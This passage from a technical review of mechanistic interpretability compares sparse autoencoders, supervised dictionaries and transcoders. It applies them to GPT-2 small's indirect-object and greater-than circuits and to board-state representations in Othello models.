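| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11, including 10.2 | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

The researchers worked backward from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They found the name movers by looking for large drops in the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers fed name tokens through the heads' weights. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

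One step further back, they found the S-inhibition heads, which affect where the name movers attend. These heads pass on a token signal, which identifies a name to avoid, and a position signal, which identifies a place to avoid regardless of the name there. The position signal matters more, and it originates in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving those heads' outputs the wrong position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

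If the model relies on finding a duplicate, as this account implies, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes, and it did. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John did not have this effect.

The circuit still has gaps. Running alone, it achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference, but removing all three name movers from the model lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups compensate. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads revealed little difference. A greedy search, which built up the worst set one head at a time, found discrepancies of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the whole effect they were trying to explain. The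 model also fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first one, and the circuit doesn't explain what those layers do. Wang and colleagues didn't work out exactly what the position signal encodes.

### A dictionary made from labels

By this account, three variables describe everything the heads need to know about a sentence: IO, S, and which of the two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues call the last one Pos. To build their supervised dictionary, they collected each head's activations on 20,000 labeled sentences. The direction for Mary as the indirect object, for example, is

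u(IO = Mary) = (average of a over sentences where IO is Mary) − (average of a over all sentences)

where a is the activation vector. If ā is the overall average, the reconstruction for the sentence above is

â = ā + u(IO = Mary) + u(S = John) + u(Pos = IO first)

Averaging isolates one variable because the others vary freely. The sentences with Mary as IO contain many different subjects in both orders, so the contributions of S and Pos largely cancel when ā is subtracted. If two variables were correlated, their directions would mix. For such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions jointly by least squares. A variable that a linear classifier can't detect in the activations gets directions close to zero, so adding an irrelevant variable does little harm.

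The formula is stricter than an SAE in one respect, because each direction always appears at full strength. This suits names, since Mary either is or isn't the indirect object. However, researchers have to know the variables before they can use the formula.

Makelov and colleagues test every dictionary, including this one, in three ways. They intervene on groups of heads at once because editing a single head often has an effect too small to measure.

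**Sufficiency and necessity.** The sufficiency test replaces each activation a with its reconstruction â and measures the share of the logit difference that remains. The necessity test replaces a with ā + (a − â), the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this should lower the logit difference as much as replacing a with ā alone. Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.3, falls to 1.3 with the average alone, and falls to 1.7 with the error added. The error has preserved 0.4 of the 2.0 logits that the average alone removes, so the dictionary's necessity score is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8.

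**Sparse control.** To change Mary into Anne with the supervised dictionary, they subtract u(IO = Mary) and add u(IO = Anne). To make the same change with an SAE, they run the model on both sentences and record which latents are active in each. A greedy procedure then removes latents of the old sentence and adds latents of the new one, up to a fixed number, to bring the activation as close as possible to its true value on the new sentence. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does when they patch in the true activation. They also measure how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes. Without this measurement, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos could pass by swapping a single latent, even though that swap replaces the whole activation.

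**Interpretability.** They compute the F1 score between the sentences on which a latent is active and the sentences that fit a description, such as "IO is Mary". Some descriptions combine properties, such as "S is John and comes first", and others cover sets of up to ten names (30 for SAEs trained on web text).

The supervised dictionary passes the interpretability test by construction, so the researchers used a harder one. They split the name movers' attention scores into contributions from pairs of directions, one in the query (from the attending token) and one in the key (from the token attended to). Most pairs contributed almost nothing, and nearly all the others were the ones expected from the circuit. The exception was in head 10.0, which suppresses attention to both names and distinguishes them only by Pos. It gets its information about IO from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, one layer earlier,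 although the hand-made circuit had grouped all three heads together.

### How the SAEs compared

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, used standard SAEs with a summed penalty. Makelov and colleagues trained one set on activations from IOI sentences ("task SAEs") and another on activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For comparison, they trained task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values.

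| Dictionary | Needed for an edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 direction out, 1 in | Over 80% agreement with the true intervention |
| Task SAE | 2 to 6 latents | Can edit Pos, and IO to a small extent |
| Web-text SAE | Often 32 latents or more | Noticeable effect, though sometimes even 32 fail |
| Task SAE, random fixed decoder | Similar to web-text SAE | Much worse than an ordinary task SAE |

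The 80% figure applies to IO and Pos. Edits to S are not very informative, because making no edit often produces the same next token as the true intervention.

The gap between the two kinds of task SAE shows that this test, unlike several of the standard benchmarks, can tell learned directions from random ones. But SAEs trained on the task's sentences with random directions did about as well as SAEs trained on general text with learned directions. This is a poor result for the web-text SAEs, the kind people use in practice, though these weren't the best possible examples. Depending on the head, between 20% and 90% of their latents almost never activated, and the researchers hadn't tuned them much.

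The web-text SAEs did much better on interpretability. Many of their latents had high F1 scores for descriptions that fit the head's role, namely the names being copied in the name movers' outputs and the order of the names in the induction heads' outputs. Some of these latents also made sense on ordinary text. For example, one that was active when the IO name began with E also fired on web pages just before words beginning with E. So a dictionary can contain many correctly labeled latents and still work poorly for changing the model's answer, since those latents may capture only part of the head's output.

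The gap between task SAEs and supervised directions came largely from how the SAEs were trained. A month later, in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) called their earlier choice of SAEs "unfair to SAEs". They improved the training schedule and chose the penalty and stopping point that brought edited activations closest to the true ones. They also tried gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and TopK SAEs with k = 3, one active latent for each variable. When only two latents were exchanged, as in a supervised edit, gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary and TopK SAEs mostly did better still. The version they published in 2025 describes both designs as competitive with supervised directions.

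This is a success for dictionary learning, because the SAEs were trained without information about IO, S or Pos. But knowledge of the circuit helped in choosing the SAEs, since both the value k = 3 and the sentence pairs used to select the gated SAEs came from it. Someone studying an unfamiliar behavior would have neither. The follow-up helps a little here, because it found that an SAE's L0 predicted successful edits better than the share of the logit difference preserved by its reconstructions did.

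It also doesn't settle how good a modern SAE trained on general text would be, because the IOI comparison includes only standard SAEs. A small experiment in the 2025 version bears on this, using a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In its prompts, a child loves two things, such as cats and football, and the text ends "So Anna really loved both". Patching in the true activation from a story with another animal made that animal the model's top choice among six animals 77% of the time, and a supervised edit did so 73% of the time. TopK SAEs trained on the same stories as the model fell short of that, even with eight latents changed. The model and task are different, but a better architecture alone evidently doesn't remove the disadvantage of training on general text.

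### Occlusion

Even the task SAEs consistently missed some information. The query of head 10.0 contains both IO and S, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs had a latent for most IO names but for hardly any S names.

Makelov and colleagues first checked whether they had chosen bad settings. They varied the penalty a hundredfold, tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, and trained for up to 6,000 passes over 100,000 sentences, more than the number of possible combinations of IO, S and Pos. In the best case for each role, 85% of the 216 IO names and 10% of the S names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5. There were enough latents, since a few hundred would have covered every name in both roles.

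A possible cause is that the supervised IO directions in this query are slightly longer than the S directions, so IO contributes more to the reconstruction error. The researchers tested this by subtracting a growing fraction of the IO direction from every activation and training new SAEs on the result. As IO shrank, the number of S names with their own latent rose steadily. The original activations therefore contained the S information, but the SAE had left it out and represented the larger IO component instead.

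A short calculation shows how a small difference in length can matter so much. Take a feature of length r by itself, and a latent pointing in exactly the right direction with value x. The loss is (r − x)² + λx, which is smallest at x = r − λ/2. Compared with ignoring the feature, which costs r², using the latent saves

(r − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, a feature of length 1 reduces the loss by 0.25, and a feature of length 0.8 reduces it by only 0.09. A 25% increase in length makes the reduction almost three times as large. Unlike absorption, this effect does not require one feature to imply another.

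To test whether length alone could produce occlusion, the researchers built artificial activations of the form uᵢ + vⱼ. All the vectors pointed in random directions, but the u vectors were longer on average, by the same margin as in head 10.0. At a strict F1 threshold of 0.9, SAEs easily found a latent for each u but had more trouble with the v vectors. This difference shrank and eventually disappeared as the threshold was lowered, whereas in the real head, S names were still missing at 0.5. Length is therefore part of the explanation, but the real activations probably have some other property that makes S hard to find.

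### Over-splitting

Pos has only two values, so two latents should be enough to represent it, but the SAEs used ten or more in the query of head 10.0. Each latent was active on a small subset of the sentences with a given order. The subsets barely overlapped, and nobody could identify what the sentences in a subset had in common.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain the splitting, because SAEs trained from different random starts, or on different sentences, split Pos in ways that resembled each other more than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues then reproduced the splitting in a toy model where overfitting is impossible. Each sample is a point in 100 dimensions, equal to either μ or −μ, plus random noise, where μ has length 2 and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The sign of μ plays the role of Pos. The two clouds of points hardly overlap, and a human would describe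 the data with two latents, one for each cloud. An SAE with only two latents learns exactly these two over a suitable range of penalties.

The researchers then built an SAE with 1,000 latents, drawing each latent's direction at random from the same two clouds. This SAE had a lower loss than the best two-latent SAE at every penalty they tried. They estimated the losses on fresh samples, so the result holds for unlimited data. Ordinary training also led SAEs with many latents to solutions of this kind.

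This happens because most of what an SAE has to reconstruct here is noise. The average squared length of a sample is 104, of which 100 comes from noise. Two latents along μ and −μ can account for at most 5 of that 104, whatever the penalty. With a thousand latents, the SAE can find a direction close to each sample, noise included. In a real query, differences between sentences that are unrelated to Pos could act like this noise, and the SAE would then split each value of Pos according to those differences.

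Makelov and colleagues leave open whether this is a mistake. The most economical description of the model's activity may not include a two-valued variable, in which case the SAE correctly uses something else.

### Whether IO, S and Pos are the right standard

The SAE could be right, since the weakness of any supervised dictionary is that people chose its variables. Makelov and colleagues themselves compare judging an SAE by such variables to judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree, and they describe some reasonable dictionaries that might score poorly for this reason.

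An SAE can represent "Mary" as the sum of two directions, one for the gender usually associated with the name and a smaller correction for the individual name. If the gender part is twice as long as the correction and at right angles to it, the correction latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the supervised direction for "Mary". Anyone comparing directions would wrongly conclude that the SAE doesn't represent the name.

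In another arrangement, each latent stands for two names and each name belongs to two latents, so the Mary-or-John and Mary-or-Anne latents together identify Mary. Each of these two latents would have perfect recall for Mary and a precision of one half, giving an F1 of 0.67. Replacing Mary with someone else would usually mean removing two latents and adding two, which the two-latent test doesn't allow. Makelov and colleagues suspect that their first SAEs learned something closer to this arrangement, with small overlapping groups of names, than to any other they considered.

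They reply that sufficiency and necessity don't depend on the variables, since they test only the reconstruction. The control test doesn't depend on what latents mean, and it lets an SAE use different ones for each sentence. The interpretability test allows groups of names, so a Mary-or-John latent gets full marks. The variables themselves also had to pass before anyone used them to judge an SAE. A set consisting of the first, second and third name in the sentence looked equally natural but gave worse reconstructions. Another set, which paired each name with its position, reproduced the original directions almost exactly.

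The variables are thus at least compatible with the computation, but other sets may be too. The control test still depends on them, because success means changing IO or Pos and leaving the rest alone. The objection is therefore strongest against scores that compare directions or single labels, and much weaker against the edits. The follow-up results fit this. Gated SAEs edited better than standard ones, though their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised directions. Makelov and colleagues took this as a hint that the activations have structure their three variables don't capture. They also argue that it is reasonable to demand control over the things people care about, even if the model uses different variables.

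### What SAEs added to the circuit

In one case, SAE latents improved on the human account. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the combined output of all the heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small. They used these SAEs to investigate what the position signal represents, which Wang and colleagues had left unexplained.

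They began with layer 5, which contains three of the four induction heads. They wrote the layer's output as a sum of latents plus the reconstruction error, which left the model's behavior unchanged, and then set the latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing any of three latents noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens whose earlier occurrence was right before or right after the word "and". This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the first John was on, rather than his place in the sentence or his distance from the second John.

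Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without the SAE. In one experiment, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from another sentence. That sentence had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured relative to deleting the outputs. In the other experiment, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept just 43%.

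The second number also shows that the explanation isn't quite complete, since more of the effect should have vanished if the signal depended on the word "and" alone. Perhaps the model treats "alongside" as a weaker version of "and". Tests with other words could check this.

This finding changes what Pos means but doesn't change any of its labels. In the sentences that Makelov and colleagues used, "and" always joins the two names. "IO comes first", "S is the second name" and "S comes after *and*" are therefore true of exactly the same sentences, and averaging over labels gives the same direction under all three descriptions. The supervised dictionary can thus work very well for editing the signal even if its user misunderstands what the signal is. Correcting that misunderstanding requires new sentences where only some of the descriptions are true, and here the SAE suggested which sentences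 to try.

The SAE results also cast doubt on assigning each head a single role. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose latents all seemed related. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the circuit, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Ablations that didn't use SAEs confirmed both behaviors. SAEs trained on web text have to represent a head's other jobs too, which may be one reason they work so poorly for editing names.

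Another result supports the original circuit. The latents suggested that induction head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, whereas 5.5 needs only one. On random repeated sequences, 5.5 responded strongly to a one-token match, and 5.1 only to longer ones. In the IOI sentences only the name repeats, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found 5.5 in the circuit and not 5.1.

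The experiments on the position signal cover layers 5 and 6, so they don't show whether SAEs also capture later parts of the circuit, such as the negative name movers in layers 10 and 11.

### Other tasks and ready-made SAEs

Supervised dictionaries take a lot of preparation, because someone has to find the circuit and then train a separate SAE for every query, key, value or output under study. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) automates much of this. For each variable, it takes pairs of prompts that differ only in that variable and uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection between components would change the answer. The connections with the largest estimated effects show where the variable is present, and *SAGE* computes supervised directions there. It also lets the strength of each direction vary from prompt to prompt, since most features aren't as all-or-nothing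 as names.

Venhoff and colleagues avoid training dozens of SAEs by using existing ones for the residual stream. A head adds its output to the stream, so a good residual-stream SAE must have latents for the important directions the head writes. They reconstruct the head's output from those latents by projection and report that this loses no precision. They applied the method to GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including on tasks whose circuits were unknown.

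The shortcut is less useful for the questions raised by IOI because it covers what components write but skips the queries and keys, where Makelov and colleagues saw occlusion and over-splitting. A person also still has to name the variables, so the objection about human-chosen standards applies in full.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, revisited IOI with a widely used residual-stream SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They started from the model's mistakes instead of from known variables. GPT-2 small completed 239 of their 300 sentences with the right name, and they looked for latents that were more active on the other 61. Of the SAE's 24,576 latents, the one that stood out most clearly was one that the website Neuronpedia labels as being about cryptographic keys. It was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes.

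The explanation was that John gives away "the keys" in 45 of the sentences, and the model failed on 93% of those, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered whether the word activates a representation of encryption that disrupts the circuit. However, removing the latent's contribution did not improve accuracy on the 45 sentences, which went from 6.7% (three correct) to 4.4% (two correct).

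Two further checks also weakened the case for the cryptography latent. A classifier predicted failures equally well from the raw activations and from the 100 most informative latents. When the researchers generated new sets of sentences, "the keys" still caused failures, but the cryptography latent ranked first in only one of five runs. Even in the original data, the next nine latents separated failures from successes almost as well. This also limits what the ablation can show, because other latents may have carried the same information after this one was removed.

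These failures may not involve the IOI circuit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi count any next word other than the right name as a failure, while Wang and colleagues only check which of the two names the model gives a higher probability, and by that measure the model is almost never wrong. After "John gave the keys to", a word like "the" is a natural continuation. If the model predicted a word like that, the latent was marking sentences in which a name is less likely to come next, and the circuit for choosing between names could have been working correctly.

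## The greater-than task in GPT-2 Small

IOI is a poor test of transcoders because transcoders replace MLP layers, while attention heads perform most of the known computation in the IOI circuit. The greater-than task is a better test because it depends on MLP layers. In this task, GPT-2 small is given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the second date with two digits above 32.

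*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested the model on 10,000 such sentences with varying start years and 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". The score was probability difference, the total probability of end years after the start year minus that of all other end years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, and its most likely completion was valid every time.

A model that always answered 99 would do even better on this measure without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year right after the start year minus that of the year right before it. GPT-2's score was only 6.0% because it spreads its probability over many years, but a model with constant output would show no consistent jump at the start year.

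### The circuit found by hand

To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching with a second set of sentences in which every start year ended in 01. A component that receives "01" in place of "32" should raise the probability of every year from 02 upward, including the wrong ones from 02 to 32. If patching a component lowers the probability difference, that component contributes to the comparison.

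The circuit consists of seven attention heads and MLP layers 8 to 11. At the last token, the heads attend to the final two digits of the start year and copy them. Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. The MLP layers then turn the copied year into a preference for later years. Layers 9 and 10 upweight the years after the start year, and layer 11 mostly upweights the first 50 of them. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through the other three MLP layers. Patching its direct contribution to the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its contribution to the later MLP layers lowered it by 39%.

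When only the circuit received the real start year and everything else received 01, the probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's. With these inputs swapped, it was −36.6%. The circuit also handles other sentences, such as "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17", but it operates on some that call for an earlier year too. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a later year.

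### How to read the heatmaps

Hanna and colleagues drew a heatmap for each component, with a row for every start year and a column for every possible end year. A cell is blue if the component raises the logit of that end year after that start year, and red if it lowers the logit. A head that copies the start year produces a blue diagonal, while a component that compares years perfectly produces a blue triangle to the right of the diagonal.

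No single neuron can produce this triangle. A neuron always adds the same vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, so its effect on end year e after start year s is

a(s) × w(e)

where a(s) is the activation and w(e) is the effect of the neuron's vector on the logit of e. Every row of the heatmap therefore has the same pattern at a different strength, which looks like vertical stripes. The triangle can only come from a sum of neurons. MLP layer 10 has 3,072 of them, most of which hardly affect the task. Adding up the ten most important gave a rough triangle, and adding up 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

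Quite different sets of neurons can add up to the same triangle. In this small example, with three start years and four end years, the sum lowers every end year that isn't later than the start year:

| Start year | End year 1 | End year 2 | End year 3 | End year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The greater-than computation can be built with threshold neurons or lookup neurons. The threshold neuron for year 2 is active whenever the start year is 2 or later, and it lowers the score for end year 2 only. The lookup neuron for year 2 is active only when the start year is exactly 2, and it lowers the scores for end years 1 and 2. Threshold neurons seem to use the order of the years, while lookup neurons resemble a memorized list of answers.

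Hanna and colleagues couldn't establish how GPT-2 performs the greater-than task. In a two-dimensional plot, the inputs to the MLP layers are ordered clockwise by start year, as one would expect if the model used a graded representation of number. But removing those dimensions made little difference to performance. Even removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs only lowered the probability difference to 64.7%. They concluded that the circuit could still be a lookup table inside, although one that GPT-2 applies in many contexts.

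### Transcoders in place of neurons

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the task with a transcoder for each MLP layer. The link between two latents at the same token is the product zᵢ × (Dᵢ · Eⱼ), but here the start year and the prediction are at different tokens, so the tracing also has to pass through attention. The contribution that a head brings from token t to latent j is

A × (Eⱼ · Wxₜ)

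where A is the attention weight, xₜ is the stream at token t, and W is the matrix the head applies to what it copies. This is the same as reading xₜ along a new direction, A × WᵀEⱼ. The analyst can therefore move to token t, ask which earlier latents write along that direction, and repeat. At each step, the algorithm keeps only the strongest contributions, and at the end it merges the paths into a graph.

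On one greater-than prompt, the strongest paths ran from the start year through head 9.1 to latents in MLP layer 10, which matches the circuit found by hand. Dunefsky and colleagues got similar results from the weights alone. They took the layer 10 latents that varied most across 100 start years, followed their connections back through head 9.1 to the first layer, and checked which tokens would activate those latents most. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens, although they make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

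They then compared latents with neurons as descriptions of layer 10. They ranked both by how much their activations varied across the 100 prompts, kept the top k, set the others to zero and measured the probability difference. Latents did better when k was below 24. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. Even the full transcoder fell short of the original layer.

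Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this latent raises the logits of all end years about equally, which might explain the drop. However, an exactly equal rise would not change the probabilities, because the researchers compute them over only the two-digit years. The drop must therefore come from small differences in how much the latent raises each year's logit, or from its effect on layer 11.

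The comparison is probably somewhat biased against neurons. Hanna and colleagues report that many of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 make a fairly constant contribution whatever the start year. Ranking by variance would tend to miss these neurons, and the ablation would then delete them. The transcoder also has 24,576 latents to choose from, eight times the number of neurons.

The transcoder's latents are easier to understand, at least on this task. The three that vary most each respond to a range of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow, so a few latents give a simple, approximate account of what the layer does. In a blind test on another model, Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents.

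Tracing does not always produce the right explanation. In nine trials, the researchers tried to use a latent's circuit to work out what the latent responds to, without seeing any text that activates it. They counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures. One near-success involved a latent for "caught" that responds strongly to "He was caught" and hardly at all to "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLP layers, it responded to both, at 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction that the original network makes.

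### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Networks often repeat or strengthen a computation over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then produces a chain of near-identical latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to shorten these chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. The predicted output of MLP layer ℓ is

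ŷ(ℓ) = the sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of D(k→ℓ) z(k)

where z(k) holds the values of the latents that read at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. Training fits all layers together, with a sparsity penalty. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The drawback is that a CLT can skip steps that the network really takes.

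To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph:

1. They run the model on one prompt and replace its MLP layers with the CLT. They add back the CLT's reconstruction error at every layer and token, so that the output matches the original exactly.
2. They hold the attention weights and the model's rescaling factors at their values for this prompt. The only nonlinearities left are the thresholds of the latents.
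3. They draw a node for each active latent, each input token, each reconstruction error and each likely output. The edge from one latent to another equals the first latent's value times a fixed weight, which adds up all the routes through the stream and the frozen attention heads.
4. They estimate each node's influence on the output along paths of every length and delete the least influential. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behavior explained.

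The added errors guarantee the exact match in the first step, so the match is not evidence that the CLT works like the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change activations in both versions and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grow considerably over further layers.

### Goodfire's replication

In 2025, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire applied this method to the greater-than task because they already knew much of the answer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes their CLT for GPT-2 small, which had 49,152 latents per layer (589,824 in all) and an L0 of 79. They built one attribution graph, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

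From this graph, they took the ten highest output logits and the 16 latents with the strongest edges to each, for a total of 160 latents before removing duplicates. They then ran the same sentence with about 100 start years and drew the same kind of heatmap as Hanna and colleagues. Since a CLT latent writes to several layers, they summed all the vectors it writes before computing its effect on the logits.

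In broad outline, the graph agrees with the hand-made circuit. Many latents lead from the token "11" to the last token, and the most influential ones include late-layer latents that raise larger years. In ordinary text, these latents are active just before larger numbers in a sequence, in one case before a date in Roman numerals. The heatmaps also have the vertical stripes that the neurons' heatmaps have. Individually, though, many of the latents look unlike the neurons that Goodfire compared them with. These are some of the latents it chose to display:

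| Latent | Start years on which it is active | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | All, about equally | Raises those above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 451291 | Some but not others | Mostly raises those above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Raises about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | Raises those around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises low years, lowers high ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |

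### Where the differences come from

**Latents that ignore the start year.** Latent 425104 raises 62 even after a start year of 90, which Goodfire presents as a contrast with the neurons. But each row of a latent's or neuron's heatmap is a scaled copy of the same pattern, so any unit that is active on both 1711 and 1790 and raises 62 after one must also raise it after the other. The fourth most important neuron in layer 10 also raises later years regardless of the start year. Goodfire compared its latents with heatmaps of only three neurons, which made the difference look larger than it is.

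Latent 425104 doesn't compare years by itself, so the label "greater-than" overstates what it does. Goodfire found it puzzling that the latent's strongest examples in ordinary text seem to depend on earlier dates while its heatmap doesn't. Goodfire suggests that the heatmap may miss interactions because it shows each latent separately. Alternatively, the latent may detect contexts where a large number is likely to come next, such as a chronology. Context varies a lot in ordinary text but hardly at all across 100 copies of the same sentence.

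Goodfire also warns that a method designed for neurons may not suit latents that write to many layers. This mismatch can't explain why some latents ignore the start year or respond to only a few start years. Summing a latent's decoder vectors across layers still gives one fixed vector, so the rows of its heatmap differ only because its activation changes, and the decoders don't affect the activation. Summing could distort which *end* years a latent seems to favor, and it leaves out any effect that passes through later latents.

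The graph for the 1711 prompt can only include latents that are active on that prompt. This explains why the narrow latents cluster around 11, and Goodfire expects similar latents for other start years. It doesn't explain why the latents are narrow. Dunefsky and colleagues used 100 prompts and a transcoder that writes to only one layer, and their latents also responded to ranges of years.

Goodfire also ranked latents by their effect on individual outputs, whereas Hanna and colleagues measured the probability gap between valid and invalid years. Latent 399423, which favors even years, ranked sixth of 146 for its effect on the output "20". A bias toward even years adds almost nothing to the probability gap, so the hand analysis would have missed it even if GPT-2 has one. A simple first test would be to check whether GPT-2 itself favors even end years after odd start years.

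Goodfire further suggests that this latent represents opposition in general, because it is also active on "and" in "pros and cons". This is weak evidence. Ameisen and colleagues report mislabeling several addition latents when they relied on text examples, and they found the mistakes only because they could check every possible sum.

Latent 402486, which raises low years, may not work against the task, although Goodfire describes it as seemingly incorrect. GPT-2's probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year, presumably because few wars last longer. When the start year is 1711, lowering the high years helps produce this pattern. Probability difference does not measure this, since 1795 is as valid an answer as 1715.

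In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the narrow latents to the sparsity incentive. Hanna coauthored that section. The small example above shows how this could happen. For start year 3, threshold units need three active latents with a total value of 3. A lookup unit needs only one, with a value of √3, or about 1.73, if the effects on different end years are at right angles and decoder columns have length 1. For start year 50, threshold units need 50 active latents, and a lookup unit still needs one. The sparsity incentive therefore favors a transcoder that learns a lookup table, even if GPT-2 uses thresholds. A transcoder could also implement one easily, because a single ReLU with a high threshold can pick out a short stretch of start years when they lie in order around a curve.

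Something similar may happen with addition. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show lookup latents for particular combinations of digits. They say transcoders can "shatter" such geometry.

Nobody has shown that GPT-2 relies on the ordered arrangement of years, so the narrow latents could still be accurate. The neurons are some evidence against this, because many of the important ones in layer 10 act on most start years, which a lookup table with one entry per year would not require. But the lookup entries could be spread across many neurons in superposition. Goodfire's heatmaps can't resolve this, because they show each latent separately and not the sum. Even if the sum were a perfect triangle, it would only show that the CLT reproduces the comparison, because threshold units and lookup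 units add up to the same triangle.

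## Board states in Othello and chess models

Othello and chess models see only the moves of a game, but those moves determine what is on every square, so a short program can label each position with hundreds of properties. Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder's latents against these labels. They have less to check against in the greater-than task, where nobody knows which intermediate variables GPT-2 small computes, so it is hard to tell whether a strange latent is wrong.

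In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from games of random legal play. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games for it to memorize. They still recovered the state of the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe.

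Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe is enough to read the board state from an Othello model's activations if it labels squares "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Zhang's *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports that, in a smaller model for a 6 × 6 board, linear probes reached 98.0% accuracy with the "mine" and "theirs" labels and 75.5% with "black" and "white".

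The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. Let r = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and r = −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t = 1 when Black is to move and t = −1 when White is. The disc is black when r × t = 1. A model can store r and t along two directions, but no weighted sum of r and t equals their product, so a linear probe for black and white fails even though r and t together determine the disc's color.

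Nanda and colleagues also shifted the model's activations along their probes' directions to change the board it represented, and its predicted moves changed to match. If an SAE fails to recover the board, the reason therefore can't be that the model lacks a linear representation of it.

### Nine latents out of 180

In 2024, Robert Huben tested whether an SAE would find these directions without labels. He trained his own OthelloGPT and an SAE with 1,024 latents on its residual stream at layer 6. He looked for 192 properties, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares.

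Huben scored each latent as a classifier using AUROC, the probability that the latent's value is higher on a random position with the property than on a random position without it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. Linear probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the properties, and the 12 exceptions all concerned the four center squares, which start the game occupied. Huben used the same 0.9 cutoff for the latents.

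Only nine properties had a latent that passed, and all nine were of the form "this square is empty". Those properties are easy because a square outside the center is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs can never change color. The best score for ownership of any other square was 0.83. Ten SAEs with different random starts mostly found the same kinds of squares.

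Huben had tied the encoder and decoder weights together. Commenters suggested using separate weights and training on earlier layers, and both changes helped. The best results came from layers 2 and 3, and Huben raised his headline figure to 33 of 180.

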